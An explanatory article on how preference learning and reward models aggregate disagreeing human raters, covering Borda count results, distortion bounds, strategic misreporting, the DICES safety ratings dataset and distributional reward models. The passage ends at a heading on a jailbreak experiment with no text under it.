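# Rater disagreement, hidden context and pluralistic alignment in preference learning

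## How a reward model averages people who disagree

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers show raters (also called annotators or labellers) two responses from a chatbot, record which one each rater prefers, and adjust the chatbot to write more responses like the preferred ones. Raters disagree, often for good reason. For example, one rater may find an answer about a relative's drinking tactful, while another finds it evasive. Standard training still gives each response a single score. Pluralistic alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to preserve such differences and let them affect what the chatbot does.

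Researchers can say fairly exactly which raters the single score favours. Much of the answer comes from voting theory that predates computers.

### From comparisons to one score

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score any response. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favour higher-scoring responses. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the original model. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang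 (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that under their assumptions the two methods produce the same result.

The score stands in for utility, meaning how much a response is worth to a particular person. The statistical overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that training changes which responses the chatbot produces, so the scores can end up steering it among responses that raters rarely or never compared.

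The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of the 1950s. It makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

We write r(A) for the score of response A. If A and B have equal scores, the model gives a 50% chance that a rater chooses A. That chance rises to 70% if A scores 0.85 higher and to 90% if it scores 2.2 higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If the data contained only comparisons of A and B, and 70% of raters chose A, the best fit would put A's score 0.85 above B's.

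Developers can record raters' choices as soft labels, which keep the share of raters who chose each response, or as majority labels, which keep only the winner. With majority labels, a 70–30 split and a 99–1 split get the same label. Many prominent projects have used majority labels and treated the minority's choices as noise, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026).

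Even a soft label doesn't show whether raters are individually unsure or disagree with each other. Suppose ten people compare A with B, and seven choose A. All ten might be wavering, each with about a 70% chance of choosing A, or seven might always choose A and three always choose B. The reward model is trained on the same ten choices in both cases and learns the same reward gap of 0.85. Asking everyone twice would separate the cases, because people with firm preferences would repeat their choice every time and waverers only 58% of the time. Standard training data can't separate them because it doesn't record who made which choice.

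The two cases call for different behaviour. A is a reasonable choice for all the waverers, but in the divided group it gives three people in ten the response they dislike. The last stage of training tends to increase A's lead over B. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(s × score gap), where s sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, s = 1 gives a 70–30 mix, while s = 5 gives odds of 69 to 1 in favour of A.

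### Hidden context

The rater's identity is one example of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The paper identifies four sources of hidden context.

- Unseen variables. A rater may know something that the data omits, even the day of the week.
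- Mixed objectives. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset joins comparisons in which raters chose the more helpful response to comparisons about which response was less harmful. A reward model trained on both parts has no input that marks which question the rater was answering.
- Diverse raters, whose values differ.
- Error and irrationality. A tired or careless rater behaves as if some random quantity had shifted the value of each response.

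The same mathematical description fits a rater's slip of attention and moral conviction. Utility is a function u(A, z) of the response A and a hidden variable z, which can represent either one. The recorded share for A over B is the share of z values at which u(A, z) exceeds u(B, z), with ties counting half. The data depend on z, but the reward model must produce one number per response, so it has to combine the different values of z somehow.

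### The Borda count theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning combines people's differing preferences by a voting rule called Borda count. In the version used here, a response's Borda count is its average share of wins against all the responses in the set, counting its contest with itself as half a win. Standard preference learning ranks responses in exactly the order of these counts.

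The idea of the proof is short. Raising a response's score raises its predicted wins against every rival. Leaving aside a small technical term that keeps scores finite, training settles where, for each response, predicted wins balance observed wins:

sum over rivals X of P_model(A beats X) = sum over rivals X of P_observed(A beats X)

Every response is compared against the same set of alternatives, and its predicted number of wins always increases with its score. So a response with more observed wins must get a higher score.

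Halpern and colleagues trace the balance condition to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking tournament players, with several rediscoveries since. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version without the technical term. Siththaranjan and colleagues added the application to hidden context in RLHF. The theorem needs three assumptions, none of which holds exactly in practice: unlimited data, pairs sampled uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

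Their example with three responses shows that the result can be strange. The utilities below are theirs, and the last column comes from fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the resulting shares, with C's score set to zero.

| Response | Worth to raters | Expected utility | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60%, 0 to 40% | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
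| C | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

A has by far the highest expected utility, which is a response's average worth over all raters. A majority also prefers A to each of its rivals, by 60% to 40% both times. B still gets the top score because it beats C by 90% to 10%, and wins over a weak rival count as much as wins over a strong one. The fitted scores match each response's total wins but not the results of individual pairings. They imply that A beats B 46% of the time and C 74% of the time, when the true figure is 60% for both. If C is removed, A gets the top score.

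Majority labels would have put A first. Halpern and colleagues explain that using these labels replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. The labels discard the size of each majority, which happens to help in this example.

Siththaranjan and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot for high-school students on its customers' preferences. One topic is the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that hearing about the grant is worth +10 to the 20% of customers with low incomes and −1 to the other 80%, who find it a small waste of time. The average is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so telling students is better than staying silent. But 80% of comparisons favour silence, so the reward model scores the information lower and the chatbot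 stops offering it. The students who needed it to see how they could afford college lose out. With only two options, Borda count is the same as majority rule, and neither soft labels nor more data would change the order.

### The case for averaging

However, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method recovers the ranking by expected utility when hidden context acts like random noise drawn independently for each response from the same distribution, under mild conditions on that distribution's shape. This is roughly the situation of the ten waverers. When raters share a goal and make occasional mistakes, averaging their choices is a sensible statistical method.

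Borda count also limits the influence of extreme preferences, because it in effect converts each rater's utility for a response into its rank among the alternatives and then averages the ranks. A person who desperately wants a response adds no more to its score than a person who merely likes it best. This hurts the low-income students, but it also protects everyone else from fanatics. If one rater in a hundred valued a piece of propaganda at +1,000 and the other ninety-nine each lost 5 by it, maximising expected utility would favour the propaganda, with an average gain of about 5 per person. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge both effects and warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

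Halpern and colleagues describe the same trait as a tendency to favor compromise. Borda count favors options that are broadly acceptable over those with intense support, and its critics have long complained that bland options do well. This may explain some of the blandness people notice in chatbots, though the theorem alone cannot establish that.

The usual justification for using expected utility as the yardstick is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) sets out in the context of RLHF. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles are consistent enough to have a utility function, that society's preferences meet the same standard and treat people alike, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Then society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities. A critic can still reject the premises,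 since a sum lets large gains for some people outweigh losses to others, and some welfare functions give more weight to the worst-off.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

No algorithm that learns only from comparisons can solve the Pell Grant problem in general. If the split stays 80–20 but the strengths of preference are swapped, the information is worth +1 to the minority and −10 to the majority. The average is then −7.8, so the chatbot should stay silent, yet every comparison comes out as before. A method that uses only comparisons must rank the options the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general statement with a similar pair of populations, each split evenly. Their result holds even with unlimited data.

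How often raters waver reveals something about how strongly they prefer a response, because people tend to waver less when they care more. But Halpern and colleagues show that this isn't enough to determine average utility. Populations with different average utilities can produce the same share of choices for each response even when each rater chooses with some randomness, unless the probability of choosing a response increases linearly with its utility advantage. The Bradley–Terry curve flattens at the ends, so strong and very strong preferences produce similar choice probabilities.

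Solving this problem requires collecting different information from raters. If they gave honest numerical utilities on a common scale, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average. Few people can do that reliably, so developers ask for comparisons instead. A more modest option is to collect two comparisons from each rater and record that they came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain structural assumptions, this is enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. With only one comparison per rater, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong opposing preferences. The time a rater takes to answer also gives some information about how strongly they feel.

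### How much utility is lost

Gölz and colleagues use distortion to measure how far training falls short of the best possible average utility. Distortion is the average utility of the best possible chatbot divided by that of the chatbot training produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, users get on average a third of the utility they could have had. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, in which the parameter β sets how closely choices follow utility.

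When each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. The proof uses a population much like the Pell Grant customers, with a small minority that loves one response and a majority that mildly prefers anything else, balanced so that every contest ends 50–50. Gölz and colleagues give the example of raters who would pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, which makes β about 4.6 and the minimum distortion about 2.34. Borda count can do worse, but their upper bound for it is the square of that minimum, or about 5.5. Another training method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the minimum. It drops the single score and trains the chatbot to win at least half of its comparisons against any rival version of itself.

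These bounds for Borda count apply when nothing keeps the chatbot close to its starting point and the pairs come from independent draws. Real training meets neither condition, and the choice of pairs has a surprisingly large effect.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when no set of scores can match the data, the Bradley–Terry fit is the closest available match, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it. So changing which pairs are compared can reverse the order of A and B in the table above, even when the raters and their opinions stay the same. A leads by about 0.4 if nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, but B leads by about 1.8 if raters hardly ever see that pair and mostly compare each of the two with C.

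Near-copies cause a related problem. Language models often write one answer in many wordings, and each extra paraphrase of C would add another comparison that B wins by 90% to 10%. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many others close to them, but someone has to decide which responses count as close. They also report a problem with assuming that each response's score can be set freely. Real reward models compute all scores from shared parameters, and in a simple linear version this can place one response above another even when every rater prefers the other.

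Gölz and colleagues construct an extreme case of the sampling problem. One popular response appears in nearly every comparison, but the starting model almost never writes it, and the penalty for drifting from that model prevents training from changing this. The chatbot is left to choose between a response that most people like a little and one that a tiny minority loves. Raters have hardly ever compared these two directly, so each one's score depends on how often it beats the popular response. The minority's favourite does so slightly more often, so training picks it. The resulting distortion grows exponentially with β. If the two members of a pair are not drawn independently, the equivalence with Borda count no longer holds and there is no limit on the distortion. This is a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by a Bradley–Terry fit to users' votes,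 because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

Newer work suggests that RLHF copes better with differences between users than the 2025 results might imply. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier analysis, studies the case that analysis left open, in which the compared responses come from the same distribution as the starting model's own output. In that case, RLHF with a cap on the scores has a distortion proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. When the two distributions differ, distortion in a representative setting grows roughly as β × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the mismatch. The exponential loss therefore comes from the mismatch, not from RLHF in general. This makes it safer for developers to use comparisons of the starting model's own responses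 than comparisons borrowed from another model. However, the result is about averages, and a decent average is compatible with the Pell Grant outcome.

### Raters who misreport

The discussion so far assumes that raters are honest. Voting theorists have long known that Borda count gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this applies to RLHF. In the table, the 60% of raters who love A also prefer B to C. If just over a sixth of them, a little more than 10% of all raters, claim to prefer C to B, then B's share against C falls from 90% to just under 80%. B's Borda count drops below 0.57, and A takes first place. The raters who lied get a response worth 10 to them instead of 3. Here the lie also happens to raise average utility, but the same tactic can defeat a good compromise.

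Methods built for diverse raters are no safer from raters who misreport their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examine two such methods, one that maximises average welfare and one that protects the worst-off rater, and prove that raters can gain by misreporting under either. Under the welfare-maximising method, a single rater can, in the worst case, make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the responses that nobody, including that rater, really cares about.

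A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any such method can deliver as little as 1/k of the achievable average welfare. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Both can serve everyone else terribly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof rule, which means drawing one rater by lot and doing what that rater wants.

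Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a compromise that estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median on every feature, and chooses behaviour that does well under a cautious reading of the result. One person's exaggeration barely moves a median. Under extra assumptions about the range of behaviour available to the chatbot, the gain from lying shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons, and the outcome approaches the best average if the number of raters grows as well. The method requires a record of which rater made each choice, which is lost when preference data is pooled.

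These proofs do not address how often raters actually do any of this. Paid raters following instructions presumably have little motive, while users who know that their feedback will shape a public chatbot have more. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems. An and Du also observe that even developers who mean to stay neutral between their raters adopt a voting rule, usually Borda count, when they choose a training objective.

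## Collecting ratings that show who disagrees and how much

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) keeps a record of individual raters, which standard preference data lacks. DICES, short for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, contains more than 2.5 million answers from almost 300 people about whether a chatbot's replies were safe. Each answer has an anonymous rater ID, and most include the rater's gender, age group and race or ethnicity.

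Each rater judged the safety of one reply at a time instead of choosing between two, so researchers can't fit a Bradley–Terry model to the ratings directly. But separate ratings can show that two replies are both safe or both dangerous, which a forced choice can't.

### The design of DICES

The conversations in DICES come from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe reply, over at most five turns. Raters judged the last reply. Provocation probably produces more borderline cases than everyday chat does, so the rates of unsafe replies in DICES do not describe ordinary use.

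The team made two datasets. The larger one allows comparisons between countries, and the smaller one allows closer comparisons between groups within the United States.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173 in the US and India | 123 in the US |
| Raters removed for poor quality | 13 | 19, leaving 104 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123, or 104 after removals |
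| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Expert gold label | No | Yes |

Every rater in DICES-350 rated every conversation, whereas each rater in DICES-990 saw only some, so differences between groups in DICES-350 can't come from having seen different conversations. The team wanted 120 raters for DICES-350, split equally among 12 groups that crossed three age bands with four racial or ethnic groups. The final pool came fairly close to equal numbers by ethnicity but not by age, with 49 members of Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 older people. Equal groups make comparisons more precise, but they don't match the US population, so a national estimate requires reweighting them.

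Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". Just over 60% of the verdicts in DICES-350 were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Under this rule, a rater who wrongly clicks "yes" 1% of the time on each of 16 questions would label about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe. The rule also gives the same label to a product promotion and an incitement to hatred, although the dataset includes the separate answers needed to tell them apart.

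Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, add that the team also looked for raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, and inspected their answers by hand before excluding anyone. This criterion is awkward for a dataset meant to preserve disagreement because, although the manual check helps, sincere raters with very unusual views were still the most likely to be wrongly removed. The published files include the flagged raters, so other researchers can repeat the analysis with them.

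### How many raters are enough

Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item. Suppose 33% of people would call a conversation unsafe and the rest would call it safe. If three raters are chosen at random, a majority will call it unsafe about 25% of the time (3 × 0.33² × 0.67 + 0.33³), and all three will call it safe about 30% of the time (0.67³). The same conversation can therefore be labelled unsafe or uncontroversially safe, depending on who rates it. With 104 raters, the measured share who call it unsafe would usually fall between 24% and 42%, and the chance of an "unsafe" majority would be less than one in a thousand.

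When a panel is small, the choice of raters can also determine which AI model wins a comparison. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the emojis that language models chose for sentences. Dropping one rater changed the winner in two cases out of three, and one model moved between first place and last. The choice of model accounted for 0.7% of the total variation in scores, while differences between raters accounted for 22%.

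Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used DICES-350 to estimate how many ratings it takes to tell a good model from a worse one. They simulated the good model by redrawing answers from the human raters, and the worse one by doing the same and then randomly changing 30% of the answers. Some measures that compare the full spread of ratings could separate the two with 1,000 ratings, best arranged as 10 conversations with 100 ratings each. Accuracy against the most popular label needed 5,000, best arranged as 125 conversations with 40 each.

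They also found that ignoring rater identity makes results look more certain than they are. A harsh rater lowers the scores of every conversation they rate, so 40 answers from one person carry less information than 40 answers from different people. In the simulation, ignoring rater identity lowered the p-value for accuracy (the probability of a difference at least that large by chance) from 0.045 to 0.019 with no new data.

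*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reported that, on a fixed budget, fewer items with up to 100 ratings each can give more reproducible results than more items with fewer ratings. But the right number of ratings per item depends on the purpose. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) estimate how far raters' group membership explains opposing camps of opinion, and find that using more than 20 raters per item adds little reliability. On a dataset of toxic comments, Pandita and colleagues often got the best results for majority-label measures with one rating per comment. A test with only 10 conversations would miss most kinds of harm, however many people rated each one.

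### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each flag 20% of items and agree on 80%. By chance, they would both flag 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. This is much lower than 80%, but it is fair because each rater flagged only half of the items that the other flagged.

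Kappa's correction for chance agreement can be severe when one answer dominates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether human reviewers' criticisms of research papers were correct. They agreed on 84.7% of the criticisms, yet kappa was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81 for the same judgements.

The choice of measure also changes the conclusions about DICES. Aroyo and colleagues compared agreement within racial and ethnic groups. Latine raters agreed with each other most when measured by inter-rater reliability, the family of measures that includes kappa. White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least when measured by the average share of a group that chose its most popular answer, and a measure based on entropy gave the same result. The results can differ because inter-rater reliability corrects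 for agreement expected by chance and the other two measures don't. If every member of a group flagged a random 10% of conversations, about 90% would choose the most popular answer each time, but their agreement beyond chance would be zero. Researchers who claim that one group is more united than another therefore need to name the statistic they used.

None of these numbers shows whether raters form opposing camps. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos use a polarization score based on whether the ratings have a second peak. The score is the second peak's rise above the neighbouring answer on the side of the main peak, divided by the height of the main peak. If 60% of raters choose "safe", 6% "unsure" and 33% "unsafe", the score is (0.33 − 0.06) / 0.60 = 0.45. If the 33% had chosen "unsure" and the 6% "unsafe", the score would be zero because there would be no second peak.

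### How much demographics explain

Homan and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Seventy percent of the Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. The history of racist violence in the United States makes a real difference plausible. But the groups had only 23 and 25 members, so the margin of error around the 34-point gap extends from roughly 7 to 60 points. The researchers also picked this conversation as an illustration.

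They fitted a multilevel model to all 1,340 conversations. It estimates how likely each rater is to say "unsafe", how likely each conversation is to be rated unsafe, and how much demographics add. Demographics and the phase of data collection together explained 28% of the variation, or 30% when the model allowed for combinations such as race with gender. Adding the rater's and the conversation's identity raised the figure to 60%. A model with those identities but no demographics explained 59%.

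The 28% overstates the role of demographics, because the phases used different conversations and phase had the largest effect. Race had little clear effect on its own, but it mattered in combination with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call conversations unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Age had a clear effect on its own, with younger raters calling more conversations unsafe.

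Later work also finds that demographics have modest effects. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos measured how much each group contributed to polarization on the DICES questions about unfair bias. Ethnicity contributed most, but no group scored above 0.14 in absolute value on a scale from −1 to 1. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) studied labels of sexism in tweets and found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation, while demographics and residual error together accounted for the other 8%.

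Developers need a diverse pool of raters so they don't miss reactions like those to the lynching conversation. They also need to keep each rater's ID, because demographic groups don't explain most of the difference between individuals.

### When the crowd and the experts differ

Every conversation in DICES-350 has a gold label, the answer that the dataset treats as correct. One in-house trust-and-safety expert assigned it, and a pool of five experts verified it. The crowd's majority label differed from the gold label on 34% of all conversations. On 30%, the gold label was "unsafe" and the crowd's was not, while the reverse was true on 4%.

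Raters' lack of expertise could explain much of this. An expert may recognise a coded insult or dangerous medical advice that most people overlook, and people who lack the knowledge will all err in the same direction. But these experts also write the guidelines for raters, so the gold label partly measures compliance with company policy. A rater who understands a reply may still disagree with the label because they think the policy is too strict.

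Majority voting probably widens the gap between the crowd and the experts, because a reply that 45% of raters call unsafe is still labeled "safe". A lower threshold for labeling a reply "unsafe" would bring the crowd's labels closer to the experts' without changing any individual rating.

Some raters also followed the experts more closely than others. Homan and colleagues estimate that an Indigenous rater's chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% when experts considered it benign to 53% when they considered it extreme. For White raters, the chance rose by 11 percentage points. Only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so this difference is tentative but worth following up.

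A more direct test would be to show raters the expert's written reason, which DICES records, and ask them to rate again. Raters who disagreed because they had missed a fact should then change their answers, while most of those who disagreed because of their values should keep theirs. Without such a test, it seems unwise to assume that the gold label is correct on contested political questions or that the crowd's label is correct on medical ones.

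### Error or sincere difference

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement as an end in itself, even when it doesn't improve a model's performance. They distinguish it from error, meaning labels given for invalid reasons, such as a misread instruction or a misclick. They also distinguish it from ties, because raters who all report no preference agree with each other. The distinction is sound but difficult to apply, and Aroyo and colleagues list this difficulty among the unsolved problems of DICES.

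Attention checks and response times catch people who aren't reading. They don't catch a careful rater who has misunderstood the question.

Repeat ratings can distinguish raters who waver from those with firm views, and they also give an estimate of random error. Suppose each rater slips on 10% of items, independently each time. Raters will then contradict themselves on 18% of repeated items (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and two people with identical views will contradict each other at the same rate. If different people are found to disagree on 30% of items, slips alone can't explain it. DICES has only one verdict per rater per conversation, so it doesn't allow this comparison. Repeat ratings can also mislead, because people may remember their first answer and a consistent misunderstanding looks the same as a firm belief.

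Written reasons can expose such misunderstandings. Xu and colleagues report that these reasons help put a disagreement in context but don't fully settle whether it is an error.

The best evidence about preference data specifically comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*. They obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets of comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where all the preferences were slight or tied. They then labelled samples of these pairs with one or more of ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes.

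| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
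| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or fabrications in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that individual taste or an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Much of the variation therefore concerns fairly ordinary matters, such as answer length, rather than deep moral conflict. If a prompt is unclear, the chatbot can resolve that without a theory of pluralism by asking what the user meant.

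The 75% figure doesn't rule out frequent carelessness. The authors assigned causes by examining the examples, and a misclick on two answers of different lengths could easily look like a preference for brevity. The "errors" in the table are faults in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently. The authors agreed moderately with each other on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

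Their experiments confirm that reward models can miss these divisions. A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning when raters agreed and 80% when they diverged. Training on every rater's label lowered both figures to about 67%, but the model's confidence still didn't distinguish the two cases.

### Diverse raters, similar responses

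Even a varied pool of raters can't express a preference for a response they aren't shown. For example, a grieving person may want a reply that draws on religious faith, but if all the candidate replies offer secular advice, choosing among them won't reveal that wish.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) measured how common this problem is. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses for each. Three of the responses expressed different values, and the fourth was a language model's default answer.

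The main analysis scored people's choices on two scales from cross-national research on values. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing physical and economic security to valuing self-expression. People varied widely within every country. The English responses of 21 language models clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends, and only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both scales.

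Sampling four answers from a model produced at least one traditional response only 15% of the time on average. The figure rose to 60% when the researchers instead asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely.

They then tested whether chatbots could learn a preference for each end of the two scales through fine-tuning. With ordinary samples, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned chatbots beat their untrained versions only about as often as chance. With the more varied samples, they won roughly 70–90% of the time. Another language model acted as both rater and judge, so the experiment shows that a consistent preference can be learned from the varied samples, but it doesn't show that real users liked the results.

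The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from a separate group of 3,603 paid raters. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and raters explained 44% of the choices in writing. The median rater made 67 comparisons, which is enough to begin studying individual preferences as well as averages.

### Preferring one response and accepting several

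Even with varied responses, a forced choice hides whether a rater rejected the other response or liked it slightly less. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not and explain why in writing. The 107 prompts covered locally sensitive subjects such as religion and language, and three participants judged each prompt. In 70% of these judgements, the participant accepted more than one response. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority.

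The 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that many at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The written reasons are stronger evidence. For example, some participants accepted both a practical answer about using Malay in a private company and one that explained the tension between national identity and workplace norms.

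The study did not collect raters' favourites, so it can't show how often people prefer one response while accepting another. It does show that raters readily accept several responses when the form allows it. Training a chatbot on a single winner would teach it to avoid some of those acceptable responses. Asking raters to pick a favourite and also judge whether each response is acceptable would distinguish a mild preference from an objection.

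## Training a reward model to predict a spread of scores

A reward model that outputs only one number per response loses much of the information in detailed ratings. Even with soft labels, a small gap between two scores could mean either that the responses are about equally good or that people disagree sharply about them. Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the reward model to output a distribution of utilities for each response. Ideally, a response that everyone finds fairly good gets a narrow distribution, and a response that some people love and others hate gets a wide one.

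### Two versions of DPL

The mean-and-variance version assumes that a response's utilities follow a normal curve. The reward model outputs the curve's mean, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, and predicts choices with this formula:

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, A has a 92% chance of beating B. If both standard deviations are 2, the chance falls to 64%. When a rater chooses A, the training loss is −log P(A beats B), which is large if the model gave that choice a low probability.

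The categorical version replaces the normal curve with a probability for each of ten evenly spaced utilities from 0 to 1. To predict how likely A is to be preferred to B, it adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which A's utility is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Unlike a normal curve, which has only one peak, this version can represent two camps by putting, say, 80% of the probability near the bottom of the scale and 20% near the top.

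In both versions of DPL, the spread describes differences that would remain even with unlimited data. It doesn't measure uncertainty from scarce data. A reward model trained on few comparisons about tax law, for example, may score tax advice badly, but more comparisons would fix that. A narrow spread therefore doesn't show that the model was trained on enough data to be reliable.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried DPL on an artificial problem with known utilities. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its number for everyone, while a hidden coin flip made each higher option worth either double its number or nothing. DPL correctly assigned the wide distributions to the options above 0.8.

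They also use DPL to estimate how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, with a version of the statistic r²:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

The variance of the mean scores measures how much responses differ from each other, and the variance of the scores within a response measures how much its utility depends on hidden context. If r² is 0.53, the visible text explains 53% of the variation in utility and hidden context explains the other 47%. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the responses with the widest spreads before releasing a chatbot.

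### Choosing by the low end of the distribution

A developer can also use the spread to make a chatbot more cautious by ranking responses on a low quantile instead of the mean. The 1% quantile is the utility below which 1% of the distribution falls. In a normal distribution, it is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean.

Suppose a safe answer has a mean score of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while a harmful one has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0, because raters judging helpfulness liked it and raters judging harm did not. Ranking by the mean puts the harmful answer first. At the 1% quantile, the safe answer scores 1.0 − 2.33 × 0.3 = 0.30 and the harmful one scores 1.5 − 2.33 × 1.0 = −0.83, so the safe answer ranks first. Any quantile below about 24% gives the same ranking.

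This rule nearly gives a veto to whoever likes a response least. That seems reasonable when the response might give dangerous advice. It is less attractive for political questions, where almost any substantive answer has some fierce opponents and a bland one may have none.

The normal curve can also make the lowest scores look worse than they are. In the Pell Grant example, 20% of students valued information about the grant at +10 and the rest valued it at −1, which gives a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. A normal curve with those figures has a 1% quantile of about −9, although nobody valued the information at less than −1. Because the curve is symmetric, the low-income students' high scores also stretch it downward, which counts against the response they need. The categorical version can avoid this.

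### The jailbreak experiment

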